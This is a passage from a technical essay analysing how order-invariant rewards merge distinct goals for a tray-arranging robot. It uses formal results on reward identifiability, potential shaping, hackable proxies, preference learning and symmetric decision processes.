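A multiset of words doesn't record which noun a number modifies, just as it doesn't for colours. "Two cubes and three spheres" contains the same words as "three cubes and two spheres", and $k$ different numbers can be matched with $k$ kinds of object in $k!$ ways. Winoground includes the caption "there are three people and two windows" and the same caption with the numbers swapped.

Unlike a colour, however, a number can also be expressed by repetition. An instance multiset has an entry for each object, so "two cubes and three spheres" becomes cube, cube, sphere, sphere, sphere, and swapping the numbers gives a different multiset. If a scene's multiset counts objects this way, it records the numbers correctly, and the ambiguity comes entirely from the instruction. A program could remove the ambiguity by rewriting the instruction as "cube cube sphere sphere sphere" before computing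 the reward.

Changing a number is different from exchanging two numbers. "Two cubes" and "three cubes" differ in both their word multisets and their instance multisets, so order-invariance alone does not merge them. They merge if the reward uses only the set of instances, in which a cube is either present or absent. All positive numbers are then equivalent, so the 25 goals that ask for one to five cubes and one to five spheres form a single class.

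They also merge if the reward normalises the counts, as the cosine does. Stanford NLP's *Dot products* explains why search engines do this: two documents can have the same relative distribution of terms although one is far longer, and dividing by the lengths of their vectors removes that difference. For a robot that is supposed to fetch a certain number of objects, this is a disadvantage. Write a scene with two cubes and three spheres as the vector (2, 3). Its cosine with the exchanged counts is

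$$\cos\big((2,3),(3,2)\big) = \frac{6 + 6}{\sqrt{13}\,\sqrt{13}} = \frac{12}{13} \approx 0.92,$$

and its cosine with twice as many of each is

$$\cos\big((2,3),(4,6)\big) = \frac{8 + 18}{\sqrt{13}\,\sqrt{52}} = \frac{26}{26} = 1.$$

The reward gives the exchanged scene a lower score than the scene the user asked for, but it gives four cubes and six spheres the same score as the requested scene. Two vectors of counts have a cosine of 1 exactly when one is a multiple of the other. With 20 cubes and 20 spheres to choose from and room for 20 objects in total, four scenes get the full score: (2, 3), (4, 6), (6, 9) and (8, 12). Some other scenes also score well. One cube and one sphere have a cosine of 0.98 with the requested counts, which is higher than the exchanged scene's.

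Without the normalisation, a robot would get a higher reward for fetching too many objects, because the dot product of (2, 3) with itself is 13, while with (4, 6) it is 26. A reward equal to minus the distance between the two vectors works better. It is 0 for the requested scene, −1.41 for the exchanged one and −3.61 for the doubled one. Alternatively, the designer can require the robot to always place exactly five objects. No other possible scene then has the same proportions as (2, 3), and the cosine separates all counts.

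Exchanges also become harder to detect as the numbers grow. For $n$ cubes and $n+1$ spheres, the cosine with the exchanged counts is

$$\frac{2n(n+1)}{n^2 + (n+1)^2} = 1 - \frac{1}{2n^2 + 2n + 1},$$

which is 0.8 for one and two objects but 0.994 for nine and ten. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* reports that image–text models do count small numbers better than large ones. It links this to the captions in the training data, in which annotators switch from exact numbers to phrases such as "several" or "group of" as numbers increase. The geometry of the cosine may not contribute at all, since CLIP's vectors are not tables of counts. Nothing forces its vectors for "two cubes" and "three cubes" to point in the same direction.

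The table compares the edits, where "same" means that the edit leaves the representation unchanged. To make scenes with relations comparable, the instance multiset lists each relation in both directions, so the multiset for "cube left of sphere" also contains "right of", and the one for "dog chases cat" also contains "is chased by".

| Edit | Same goal? | Word multiset | Instance multiset | Set of instances | Normalised instance multiset |
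|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red cube, blue sphere → blue cube, red sphere | no | same | same | same | same |
| cube left of sphere → sphere left of cube | no | same | same | same | same |
| cube left of sphere → cube right of sphere | no | different | same | same | same |
| cube left of sphere → sphere right of cube | yes | different | same | same | same |
| dog chases cat → cat chases dog | no | same | same | same | same |
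| dog meets cat → cat meets dog | yes | same | same | same | same |
| two cubes, three spheres → three cubes, two spheres | no | same | different | same | different |
| two cubes → three cubes | no | different | different | same | same |
| two cubes, three spheres → four cubes, six spheres | no | different | different | same | same |

### Several exchanges at once

Exchanges can be combined. Starting from "red cube left of blue sphere", exchanging the colours, the shapes, both or neither gives the four trays that contain each colour and each shape once.

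The other eight trays form four classes of two: both cubes, both spheres, both red pieces or both blue pieces. The two trays in each class differ only in which piece is on the left. The twelve possible arrangements therefore fall into five classes, each with at least two members, so a reward that ignores order on both sides cannot single out any arrangement the user describes.

For a row of $k$ objects with different colours and different shapes, there are $k!$ ways to assign the colours to positions and $k!$ ways to assign the shapes, so the class has $(k!)^2$ members. If the objects' positions don't matter, it has only $k!$ members, as in the section on attributes.

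| Objects | Bindings if positions don't matter | Arrangements in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 36 |
| 4 | 24 | 576 |
| 5 | 120 | 14,400 |

A robot that chose evenly among the members of its class would build the right row of five about once in 14,400 attempts. Repeated colours or shapes reduce the number in the same way as before. If the colours occur $m_1, \ldots, m_r$ times and the shapes $n_1, \ldots, n_q$ times, the class has

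$$\frac{k!}{m_1! \cdots m_r!} \times \frac{k!}{n_1! \cdots n_q!}$$

members. "Red cube left of blue cube" has two different colours and a repeated shape, which gives 2 × 1 = 2.

### Goals the robot cannot reach

These numbers assume that the robot can build every scene in the class. Suppose the table holds only a red cube and a blue sphere. The robot then cannot build the scenes that need a blue cube and a red sphere, which leaves two full trays that differ only in which piece is on the left. If the instruction says "beside" instead of "left of", both trays fulfil it and the order-invariant reward does no harm. When the table holds exactly the $k$ pieces that the user asks for, the number of rows the robot can build falls from $(k!)^2$ to $k!$, or from 14,400 to 120 for five pieces.

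Skalse and colleagues call a state reachable if some possible run from an initial state includes it. Rewards in unreachable states don't affect the return, so they can't lead the robot to a wrong scene. Only the reachable scenes in the class therefore need to be counted.

Removing pieces makes the confusion harmless for some instructions, but the goals remain indistinguishable. A user who types "blue cube left of red sphere" is now asking for something impossible, but the robot can still collect the full reward by putting the red cube and the blue sphere on the tray. Someone who monitored only the reward would conclude that the task had succeeded.

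Physical constraints can rule out most goals. DECSTR's nine yes-or-no facts have $2^9 = 512$ combinations, but Akakzia and colleagues report that the arm can reach only 35 of them. In *Help Me Explore* (2022), which extends the task to five blocks and 30 facts, about 70,000 of roughly a billion combinations are reachable. Most of the others are contradictory or unstable, such as two blocks that are each above the other.

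But few of these impossible combinations are rearrangements of possible ones. A stack of three blocks can have six different orders, and the arm can build all of them. Ignoring which block is where, the 35 reachable arrangements fall into nine types:

| Type of arrangement | Number |
|---|---|
| No blocks close together | 1 |
| One close pair | 3 |
| Two close pairs | 3 |
| Three close pairs | 1 |
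| Stack of two, third block far away | 6 |
| Stack of two, third block close to the bottom block only | 6 |
| Stack of two, third block close to both | 6 |
| Pyramid of one block on two | 3 |
| Stack of three | 6 |

A reward that counted only the blocks and the relations between them would distinguish at most these nine types. The arm could learn from it to build a stack of three, but not to put the red block on top.

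The blocks differ only in colour, so if the arm can build an arrangement, it can also build the same arrangement with two blocks exchanged. Physics therefore rules out either all the arrangements in such a class or none of them. For physics to rule out only the wrong arrangements, the objects must differ in a way that affects what the robot can do with them. If one block is a pyramid with a sharp point, for example, the arm can put the pyramid on the cube but not the cube on the pyramid. An order-invariant reward is then enough to get the right stack.

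## What theorems on reward invariance and identifiability say about the collapse

Merging two goals does harm only if the designer uses the reward to compute something that should have differed between them. Skalse and colleagues built a framework for questions of this kind, and their theorems are about rewards. The extensions to goals below, and all calculations on the tray, are elementary derivations that do not come from published theorems.

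### How ambiguity passes from one object to the next

We can compute many objects from a reward function $R$, such as the set of optimal policies, the return of every run, or the choices a person with that reward would make between two runs. If $f(R)$ is any such object, the invariance partition of $f$ puts two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ in the same group when $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$.

If $f(R)$ is the data from which someone learns the reward, each group contains rewards that no one could tell apart, even with unlimited data. This limit is called partial identifiability. If $f(R)$ is instead what someone wants to compute from a learned reward, any reward in the same group would serve equally well, which is called ambiguity tolerance.

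Skalse and colleagues write $f \preceq g$ when

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2) \quad \text{for all } R_1, R_2.$$

The relation $f \preceq g$ means that the partition of $f$ refines that of $g$, so every group of $f$ lies inside a group of $g$. A reward learned from the data $f$ is good enough for computing $g$ exactly when this holds.

One of their propositions concerns objects computed in several steps. If $g(R) = h(f(R))$ for some function $h$, then $f \preceq g$, meaning that anything computed from $f$ is at least as ambiguous as $f$. This follows because $h$ gives the same output whenever its input is the same.

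The proof doesn't require the starting point to be a reward function. It works just as well for the chain

$$\text{goal} \;\to\; \text{reward} \;\to\; \text{optimal policy set}.$$

If two goals have the same reward function, they have the same set of optimal policies, and anything else that depends on the goal only through the reward is also the same for both. More training, a better learning algorithm or a larger policy network cannot separate them. A second source of information, such as a task reward from another sensor, can. A policy network that takes the instruction as input can also behave differently for the two goals, but the reward does not favour matching each behaviour to the right instruction.

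Goals can also merge at the second step. Under the earlier reward, which was invariant only on the state side, two instructions had different reward functions. But they have the same set of optimal policies if no tray outside the four tied ones scores higher.

Skalse and colleagues proved that when neither of two data sources refines the other, the combined data are strictly less ambiguous than either source alone. The tray scenes are similar. An order-invariant reward for "red cube left of blue sphere" leaves four trays tied. A detector that only checks whether the left piece is the red cube would accept three trays, and only the requested tray passes both tests.

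### Changes to a reward that keep its optimal policies

Some changes to a reward are harmless because they leave the optimal policies unchanged. The collapse would be harmless too if it were one of them.

The best-known harmless change is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. The designer chooses a number $\Phi(s)$ for every state, with zero for states in which the task has ended, and sets

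$$R_2(s, a, s') = R_1(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose $\Phi$ is 0.5 for a half-filled tray with the red cube on the left and 0 for all other trays. Placing the red cube there first now adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the reward, and the next placement subtracts 0.5. A successful run that starts this way has a return of 0.45 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9, as before. In general, the potential of each state along the way is added once and subtracted once with the same discount, so only the first state's potential remains. The return of a run $\xi$ that starts in $s_0$ therefore changes from $G(\xi)$ to $G(\xi) - \Phi(s_0)$. All runs from the same start shift by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

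Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number, which also leaves the ranking unchanged.

S′-redistribution changes how the reward depends on the next state, $s'$, but keeps the average reward of each action. For example, a clumsy arm might aim for the blue sphere but pick up the red one 20% of the time. A reward of 1 for the blue sphere and 0 for the red one then averages 0.8, as does a reward of 0.75 for the blue sphere and 1 for the red one (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8). The two rewards have the same optimal policies while the arm stays clumsy, but they may not if an engineer repairs it. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever an action's transition probabilities differ between the old and new environments, redistribution can give that action any average reward in the new one.

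All three are special cases of an optimality-preserving transformation. $R_2$ is such a transformation of $R_1$ if there is a function $\Psi$ on states such that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s, a, S') + \gamma\,\Psi(S')\big] \le \Psi(s) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a,$$

with equality exactly when $a$ is an optimal action in $s$ under $R_1$. Here $S'$ is the random next state, and $\Psi(s)$ is the best return available from $s$ under the new reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that the set of all optimal policies determines the reward up to optimality-preserving transformations and no further. In this theorem, an optimal policy must choose well in every state, including half-filled trays that it never reaches.

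### Why the collapse is not harmless

Let the true reward be 1 for completing "red cube left of blue sphere" and 0 otherwise. Let the collapsed reward be 1 for completing any tray with the same multiset. The table sorts the 24 possible runs by their final tray.

| Final tray | Runs | True return | Collapsed return | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The requested tray | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| The three other trays with the same multiset | 6 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.9 |
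| The remaining eight trays | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Potential shaping would change all 24 returns by the same amount, but the collapse raises only the six that end in a particular kind of wrong scene. Positive scaling cannot turn 0 into 0.9. S′-redistribution cannot change the reward of any possible placement, because each placement on the tray has only one possible result.

The half-filled tray with the blue cube on the left rules out all other optimality-preserving transformations. Under the true reward, the robot has already failed, so the three remaining placements are equally good and therefore all optimal. The definition then requires equality for all three. $\Psi$ is zero on full trays because no reward follows, so all three placements must have the same new reward. But the collapsed reward is 1 for adding the red sphere and 0 for adding either of the other two pieces.

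The values 1 and 0 don't matter. For any rule $F$, a reward that ignores order on both sides is the same for all four trays, so it cannot have the same optimal policies as the true reward.

If only the goal side ignores order, the shared reward can be right for at most one of the two users in the earlier example, because their true rewards have different optimal policies.

### Many rewards for one behaviour, many goals for one reward

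Research on identifiability usually starts from behaviour. An observer watches an agent and tries to infer its reward, and many rewards fit. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, describe exactly which ones for a soft-optimal agent, which takes every action with some probability but favours better ones. If $r(s, a)$ fits the behaviour, the others that fit are

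$$r(s, a) + c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[c(S')],$$

where $c$ can be any function of the state. This is potential shaping with $\Phi = -c$, averaged over the next state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the same limit for expert demonstrations, however many there are.

This ambiguity is often harmless. Van der Laan and colleagues showed that the logarithm of the agent's action probabilities can replace the unknown reward. It may differ from the true reward, but it gives the correct difference in value between any two policies. Researchers who need a single reward add a normalisation, such as fixing the reward of one reference action at zero in every state.

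An order-invariant reward creates the reverse ambiguity, in which several goals share one reward function. The tray has twelve instructions of the form "one piece left of another", but a reward with goal-side invariance gives them at most five different reward functions. Normalisation doesn't help, because it chooses between several rewards, and goals that share a reward function have only one.

Varying the environment doesn't help either. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), which studies agents that respond to one another, uses several environments to reduce ambiguity. This works when two different rewards lead to the same behaviour in one environment. But two goals with the same multiset have the same order-invariant reward in every environment. New environments separate only goals that merged because the original environment lacked the features to distinguish them, like the earlier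 goals with green and yellow cubes.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, criticise the framework of Skalse and colleagues as only qualitative, because it identifies harmful ambiguity without measuring the harm. They propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over the rewards that fit the data.

Suppose the robot knows only that the user wants one of the four trays in the class. Let success be worth 1, without discounting, as in Lazzati and Metelli's setting. A policy that builds tray $i$ with probability $p_i$ loses $1 - p_i$ if the user wanted tray $i$. The four probabilities add up to at most 1, so at least one is 1/4 or less, and no policy can guarantee a loss below 0.75. For the classes with only two trays, the limit is 0.5.

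### Policies that no order-invariant reward can separate

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) write a policy's return as a sum over states and actions, in which each reward is multiplied by the policy's discounted visit count, which gives earlier visits more weight. With an order-invariant reward, states that share a multiset also share a reward, so their visit counts can be added.

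For a multiset $m$ and a policy $\pi$, let

$$d_\pi(m) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \, \mathbf{1}\{b(s_{t+1}) = m\}\Big],$$

where the sum runs over the steps of the task and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. If the reward at each step is $F(b(s_{t+1}), b(g))$, grouping the steps by multiset gives the expected return

$$J_g(\pi) = \sum_m F(m, b(g)) \, d_\pi(m).$$

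The return depends on the policy only through $d_\pi$. Two policies with the same discounted visitation of multisets therefore have the same return under every order-invariant state reward. The converse also holds, because if the visitation differs for some multiset $m$, a reward of 1 for $m$ and 0 for everything else gives the policies different returns. The derivation needs only state-side invariance, since the goal stays fixed. If the reward also depends on the action, for example because it penalizes energy use, the policies have to be compared by their discounted visitation of multiset-action pairs instead.

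The tray's 20 non-empty states have only nine different multisets, four for half-filled trays and five for full ones. One policy puts the red cube on the left and then the blue sphere on the right. Its mirror image puts the red cube on the right and then the blue sphere on the left. Both policies have a visitation of 1 for {red, cube} and 0.9 for the full tray's multiset, so no order-invariant state reward separates them, even one that also scores half-filled trays.

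A third policy puts down the blue cube on the left and then the red sphere on the right. It reaches the same final multiset but passes through {blue, cube} instead of {red, cube}, so a reward that scored a lone red cube above a lone blue one would separate it from the first policy. This wouldn't help a user who wants the blue cube and the red sphere, because goal-side invariance means the reward would score starting with the red cube higher for that user too.

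### Sets of acceptable policies

A designer might describe a task by listing the acceptable policies, then look for a reward that favours them. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked when such a reward exists. Their stricter definition requires every acceptable policy to be optimal and every other policy to have a strictly lower return from the start state. Their looser definition allows acceptable policies to have different returns, as long as each has a strictly higher return than every unacceptable policy. They considered finite environments, deterministic policies, and deterministic rewards that don't depend on earlier steps.

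Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks have no such reward. In one example, an agent passes through two states with the same two actions and must choose a different action in each. Two policies do this. If both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so a policy that chooses the same action twice is optimal too. Abel and colleagues also drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments. Nearly all settings included some sets that no reward could express, and the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

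A reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise expresses "build the requested tray", so this task is not one of the difficult ones. But no order-invariant state reward expresses it under either definition, because the acceptable policy, which builds the requested tray, always has the same return as its unacceptable mirror image.

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It computes the visitation of each acceptable policy and of every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. It then uses linear programming to look for a reward that ranks the acceptable policies above the others. One can restrict the search to order-invariant rewards by requiring states with the same multiset to have the same reward.

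This search fails immediately on the tray. One acceptable policy first places the red cube on the left, but would place the blue sphere on the left if the red cube were already on the right. Changing only the policy's first action therefore produces the mirror-image arrangement. The linear program then requires a number to be larger than itself, so it has no solution.

Using several rewards instead of one doesn't help if they all ignore order. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) lets the designer use several rewards, each with a minimum return that an acceptable policy must reach. Miura calls a task consistent if no acceptable policy has the same discounted visitation as an unacceptable one, and proves that when all policies are deterministic, consistency is enough for suitable rewards and minimums to exist. With order-invariant rewards, the corresponding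 condition uses the visitation of multisets, and the tray task violates it. A colour reward and a shape reward, each with its own minimum return, would still give the acceptable policy and its mirror image the same two returns.

Even when the multiset version of the condition holds, Miura's result for deterministic policies does not carry over. A machine with three buttons gives a counterexample. The first button delivers a cube, the second a sphere, and the third either one with probability 1/2. Suppose the user accepts the first two buttons but not the third. If the reward depends only on the delivered object, the third button's expected return is the average of the other two, so it passes every threshold that both of them pass. Miura's rewards can also depend on the action, so they can penalise the third button directly.

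### Unhackable proxies and simplifications

The collapsed reward could still be a useful proxy, meaning a stand-in for the true reward, if improving it never made the true return worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a pair of rewards hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in the set with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

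Otherwise the pair is unhackable. A reward is trivial on a set of policies if every policy in the set has the same return, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank the policies in the same order.

Their main theorem covers finite environments in which every state is reachable. If the set of policies contains an open set, any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on the set of policies are equivalent. Roughly, a set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities. This condition holds for the set of all policies, the set of policies within some $\varepsilon > 0$ of the optimal return, and the set of policies that choose one action with at least some probability $\delta < 1$ in every state. Considering only good or nearly deterministic policies therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

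The true and collapsed rewards of the tray are not equivalent, so they must be hackable on all these sets. For example, one robot builds the requested tray 99% of the time and a tray with two cubes 1% of the time. Its true and collapsed returns are both 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. Another robot always puts the blue cube on the left and the red sphere on the right. Its true return is 0, but its collapsed return is 0.9, which is higher than the first robot's.

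Finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies, allow more unhackable pairs. If at least two policies in the set have different visit counts, every reward is unhackable with some non-trivial reward that is not equivalent to it. The tray's two rewards are such a pair on the deterministic policies, because a given deterministic policy always ends in the same tray and the two rewards never rank two rows of the table of returns in opposite orders.

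This depends on the user not caring which wrong tray the robot builds. Suppose the user would give half marks for a red cube on the left, whatever is on the right. The true return of "red cube left of blue cube" is then 0.45, while that of "blue cube left of red sphere" is still 0. The collapsed returns are 0 and 0.9, which reverses the ranking, so the pair of rewards is hackable even on deterministic policies.

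One might expect the collapsed reward to be a simpler version of the true one. In Skalse, Howe and colleagues' definition, $R_2$ is a simplification of $R_1$ on a set of policies if three conditions hold:

- whenever $J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi')$, also $J_2(\pi) \le J_2(\pi')$;
- whenever $J_1(\pi) = J_1(\pi')$, also $J_2(\pi) = J_2(\pi')$;
- at least one pair of policies has equal returns under $R_2$ but not under $R_1$.

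A simplification can turn differences into ties but cannot break ties. The collapsed reward creates a tie between the requested tray and the other three in its class, but it also breaks the true reward's tie between those three and the remaining eight trays, so it is not a simplification.

The true reward has no non-trivial simplification on the deterministic policies, because its returns have only two values, 0 and 0.9, and merging them makes all policies equal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues give an exact test for any finite set of policies. The test groups policies with equal return and, within each group, subtracts one policy's vector of visit counts from all the others. A non-trivial simplification exists if and only if the differences from all groups together contain at least two fewer linearly independent vectors than the visit-count vectors do.

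If the user ranks every tray in the class above every tray outside it, with the requested tray at the top, the collapsed reward is a simplification on deterministic policies, meaning that it loses detail without reversing any preference. Even a hackable pair of rewards doesn't guarantee a bad outcome, because under Skalse, Howe and colleagues' definition a pair is hackable if some change of policy raises one reward while lowering the other, whether or not training would find that change.

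### Preference data

Instead of relying on a sentence, the designer could show people pairs of runs, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the answers. A common assumption is that people make more mistakes when the returns are close. In the version that Skalse and colleagues analyse, the probability of preferring run $\xi_2$ to run $\xi_1$ is

$$P(\xi_2 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{\beta G(\xi_2)}}{e^{\beta G(\xi_1)} + e^{\beta G(\xi_2)}},$$

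where a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. They proved that unlimited comparisons of complete runs determine the reward up to two changes. One is potential shaping in which all initial states have the same potential, and the other is any change to the reward of transitions that the agent can never reach. Neither affects which run is better.

The data can therefore distinguish the goals. If $\beta = 5$, a user who wants the red cube left of the blue sphere prefers a correct run to a failed one 98.9% of the time. A user who wants the mirror image makes the opposite choice between the same two trays 98.9% of the time.

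But if the reward model ignores order in the scene, it can't learn this difference from the data. Two runs with the same discounted counts of multisets have the same return under any such model, so the formula gives exactly 50% for any $\beta$. If the reward depends only on the final tray, this applies to any two runs that end in the same class.

The failure is easy to see in the usual measure of fit during training, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. When a correct run is compared with its mirror image, the true reward reaches 0.06, while an order-invariant model stays at log 2, or about 0.69, however many answers it receives. A developer could look for pairs on which people agree but the model still gives each option a probability of about one half.

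The model also mispredicts comparisons with trays outside the class. Suppose people compare each of the four trays in the class equally often with trays outside it. They prefer the requested tray 98.9% of the time but are indifferent about the other three, so on average they choose the tray in the class (98.9 + 3 × 50)/4 = 62.2% of the time. With $\beta = 5$, the model matches this rate when the difference in return is 0.10. The correct difference is 0.9 for the requested tray and 0 for the other three.

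A model that ignores order only in the goal can learn which tray a single user prefers. The problem appears when one model serves several users and takes their instructions as input. If two users' goals are merged and each user contributes the same number of comparisons between their two trays, the best prediction is again 50%. If the first user contributes 90% of the comparisons, the model gives both users a probability of 0.9 × 98.9% + 0.1 × 1.1% = 89.1% of preferring the first user's tray. Training a separate model for each user would avoid this, since each model would no longer need the instruction.

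### Results for restricted classes of rewards

Most of the theorems above allow any reward function, whereas order-invariant rewards are a restricted class. Skalse and colleagues note that restricting the class can only reduce the ambiguity about the reward, and left rewards that are linear in a list of features to future work. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cover this case for soft-optimal agents and tasks of fixed length. Their rewards have the form

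$$r_\theta(s, a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s, a),$$

where $\phi$ is a known vector of features and $\theta$ a vector of unknown weights. They proved that two weight vectors lead to the same distribution of runs exactly when their difference lies in a certain subspace, the kernel of the Hessian of the learning objective. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives. Its kernel contains the directions in which the objective has no curvature, and it is the same for all weight vectors.

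Order-invariant rewards fit this form, with one feature for each multiset. If only the final tray counts, five weights, one for each class, describe every order-invariant reward on the tray. In this environment, two rewards lead to the same soft-optimal behaviour exactly when their returns differ by the same amount on every run. Demonstrations therefore determine the five weights up to adding the same number to all of them, which is harmless. By the usual standard, the reward is almost perfectly identifiable, but it still gives the same value to all four trays in one class.

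Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved that the squared error of the weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ demonstrations, even if no reward in the class explains the expert perfectly. In that case, the weights approach the best available approximation. On the tray, this approximation is poor. Suppose an expert always builds the requested tray and starts with either piece equally often, so that two runs have probability 1/2 each. A soft-optimal agent with an order-invariant reward gives equal probability to all eight runs that end in the class, which is at most 1/8 each. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions, is then at least log 4, or about 1.39, regardless of the number of demonstrations.

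A cosine reward also has this linear form, with the scaled image vector as the features and the scaled text vector as the weights, so the theorem shows when two sentences with different rewards lead to the same soft-optimal behaviour. If only the final tray counts, this happens when one sentence's reward exceeds the other's by the same amount on all twelve full trays. That requirement places only eleven conditions on text vectors with 512 entries, leaving at least 501 dimensions in which the vectors can differ without affecting behaviour.

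Optimal actions for restricted rewards also reveal less about the environment. In *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, Batra (2026) asked which environments have the same optimal actions for every reward of a given form. Rewards that depend on the next state distinguish the most environments, and rewards that depend only on the current state distinguish the fewest. Order-invariant rewards are even more restricted. Suppose a wiring fault makes the arm put its first piece into the wrong slot. The final multiset doesn't change, so every order-invariant reward on the final tray has the same optimal actions with or without the fault. Someone who knew all these actions could not detect the fault.

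No comparable description yet covers all restricted classes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggest studying more general reward classes next, which would include rewards computed by a neural network whose internal weights also change during training. Batra gives an explicit formula for the environments that rewards on states and actions cannot distinguish, but only a finite test for rewards on states alone.

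## Which policies are optimal for a whole class of goals

Goals in one equivalence class have the same optimal policies, but how often those policies produce the scene the user wanted depends on where the robot starts and how its actions change the state. The theorem on symmetric environments below is published, while the worked examples, the success bound and the thresholds are elementary derivations not taken from published theorems.

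### When the environment is symmetric

Let $g$ be a relabelling of states and actions. For example, a mirror that exchanges the tray's two slots turns every tray into its mirror image, and turns the action "put the red cube on the left" into "put the red cube on the right". A decision process is invariant under $g$ if

$$R(gs, ga) = R(s, a) \quad \text{and} \quad P(gs' \mid gs, ga) = P(s' \mid s, a)$$

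for all states and actions, where $P$ is the probability of the next state. Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano (2026), in *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with tic-tac-toe. A board with one cross in the top-right corner is equivalent to a board with one cross in any other corner, as long as the available moves rotate with the board.

On the tray, the mirror meets both conditions for every reward that ignores order in the scene, because a tray and its mirror image have the same multiset. Exchanging red and blue does not meet them for every such reward, because it turns a tray with two red pieces into one with two blue pieces, and the reward may be higher for one than the other. But the collapsed reward, which is 1 for the four trays in the requested class and 0 otherwise, is invariant under both the mirror and the color exchange. Applying one or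 both can turn the requested tray into any of the other three.

Write $V^*(s)$ for the highest expected return from state $s$, and $Q^*(s, a)$ for the highest expected return after first taking action $a$. If the process is invariant under $g$, then

$$V^*(gs) = V^*(s) \quad \text{and} \quad Q^*(gs, ga) = Q^*(s, a).$$

*SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves this from the Bellman equation, which expresses $Q^*(s, a)$ as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Relabelling every state and action leaves the equation unchanged, because $g$ only permutes them and the rewards and probabilities stay the same. The relabelled values therefore solve the same equation, which has only one solution, so $Q^*(gs, ga) = Q^*(s, a)$. An action is optimal exactly when $Q^*(s, a) = V^*(s)$, so $a$ is optimal in $s$ exactly when $ga$ is optimal in $gs$, and relabelling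 an optimal policy gives another optimal policy.

*Reflex* (Zhen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that at least one optimal policy is equivariant, meaning that relabelling leaves it unchanged, so $\pi(ga \mid gs) = \pi(a \mid s)$. The mirror leaves the empty tray unchanged but changes every action, so an equivariant policy must act randomly there, putting the red cube on the left and on the right with equal probability.

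Other optimal policies need not divide their choices so evenly. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, recall that a policy is optimal in every state exactly when it uses only optimal actions, in any proportions. Under the collapsed reward, all eight first placements on the tray are optimal, because each piece has exactly one partner that completes a tray in the class. The robot produces the requested tray if it starts with the red cube on the left or the blue sphere on the right and then completes the tray correctly. If it always completes the tray correctly and starts with one of these two placements with probability $p$, it fulfils the instruction with probability $p$. Its return under the collapsed reward is 0.9 for every $p$ from 0 to 1.

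The same argument applies whenever the relabelling leaves the starting state unchanged. If one optimal policy always reaches the intended scene, its relabelled version always reaches the swapped scene and is optimal too. A robot that tosses a weighted coin before it starts to choose between the two policies is also optimal, and it can reach the intended scene with any probability, depending on the weighting.

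Researchers usually study such symmetries because they make learning faster. In *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020) built them into neural networks, which then learned faster than ordinary networks on a pole-balancing task, a grid world and the video game Pong. In *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved that the bound on the number of training episodes shrinks as the symmetry makes more states and actions equivalent. The mirror and the colour exchange together sort the tray's 21 states into seven groups. But one group contains both the tray the user requested and the three wrong ones, so a robot that merges the states in each group to learn faster can no longer tell the requested tray from the wrong ones.

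### When one scene is closer

Suppose a robot moves along a track, one step at a time. Three steps to its left is a tray with the blue cube left of the red sphere, and five steps to its right is a tray with the red cube left of the blue sphere. The user asks for "red cube left of blue sphere". The order-invariant reward is 1 when the robot arrives at either tray, which ends the task, and 0 before that. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns are

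$$0.9^2 = 0.810 \text{ on the left} \quad \text{and} \quad 0.9^4 \approx 0.656 \text{ on the right.}$$

Every optimal policy goes left and so misses the goal. This holds for any discount rate $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1, because the tray that takes fewer steps to reach has the higher return.

This track is also symmetric, but the robot starts away from the centre. With the robot's start at position 0, the trays are at −3 and 5, and reflecting the track about position 1 swaps them. By the symmetry theorem, positions 0 and 2 have the same optimal value and opposite best directions.

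| Start | Return for the swapped scene | Return for the intended scene | Chance that an optimal policy reaches the intended scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.810 | 0.656 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.729 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.810 | 1 |

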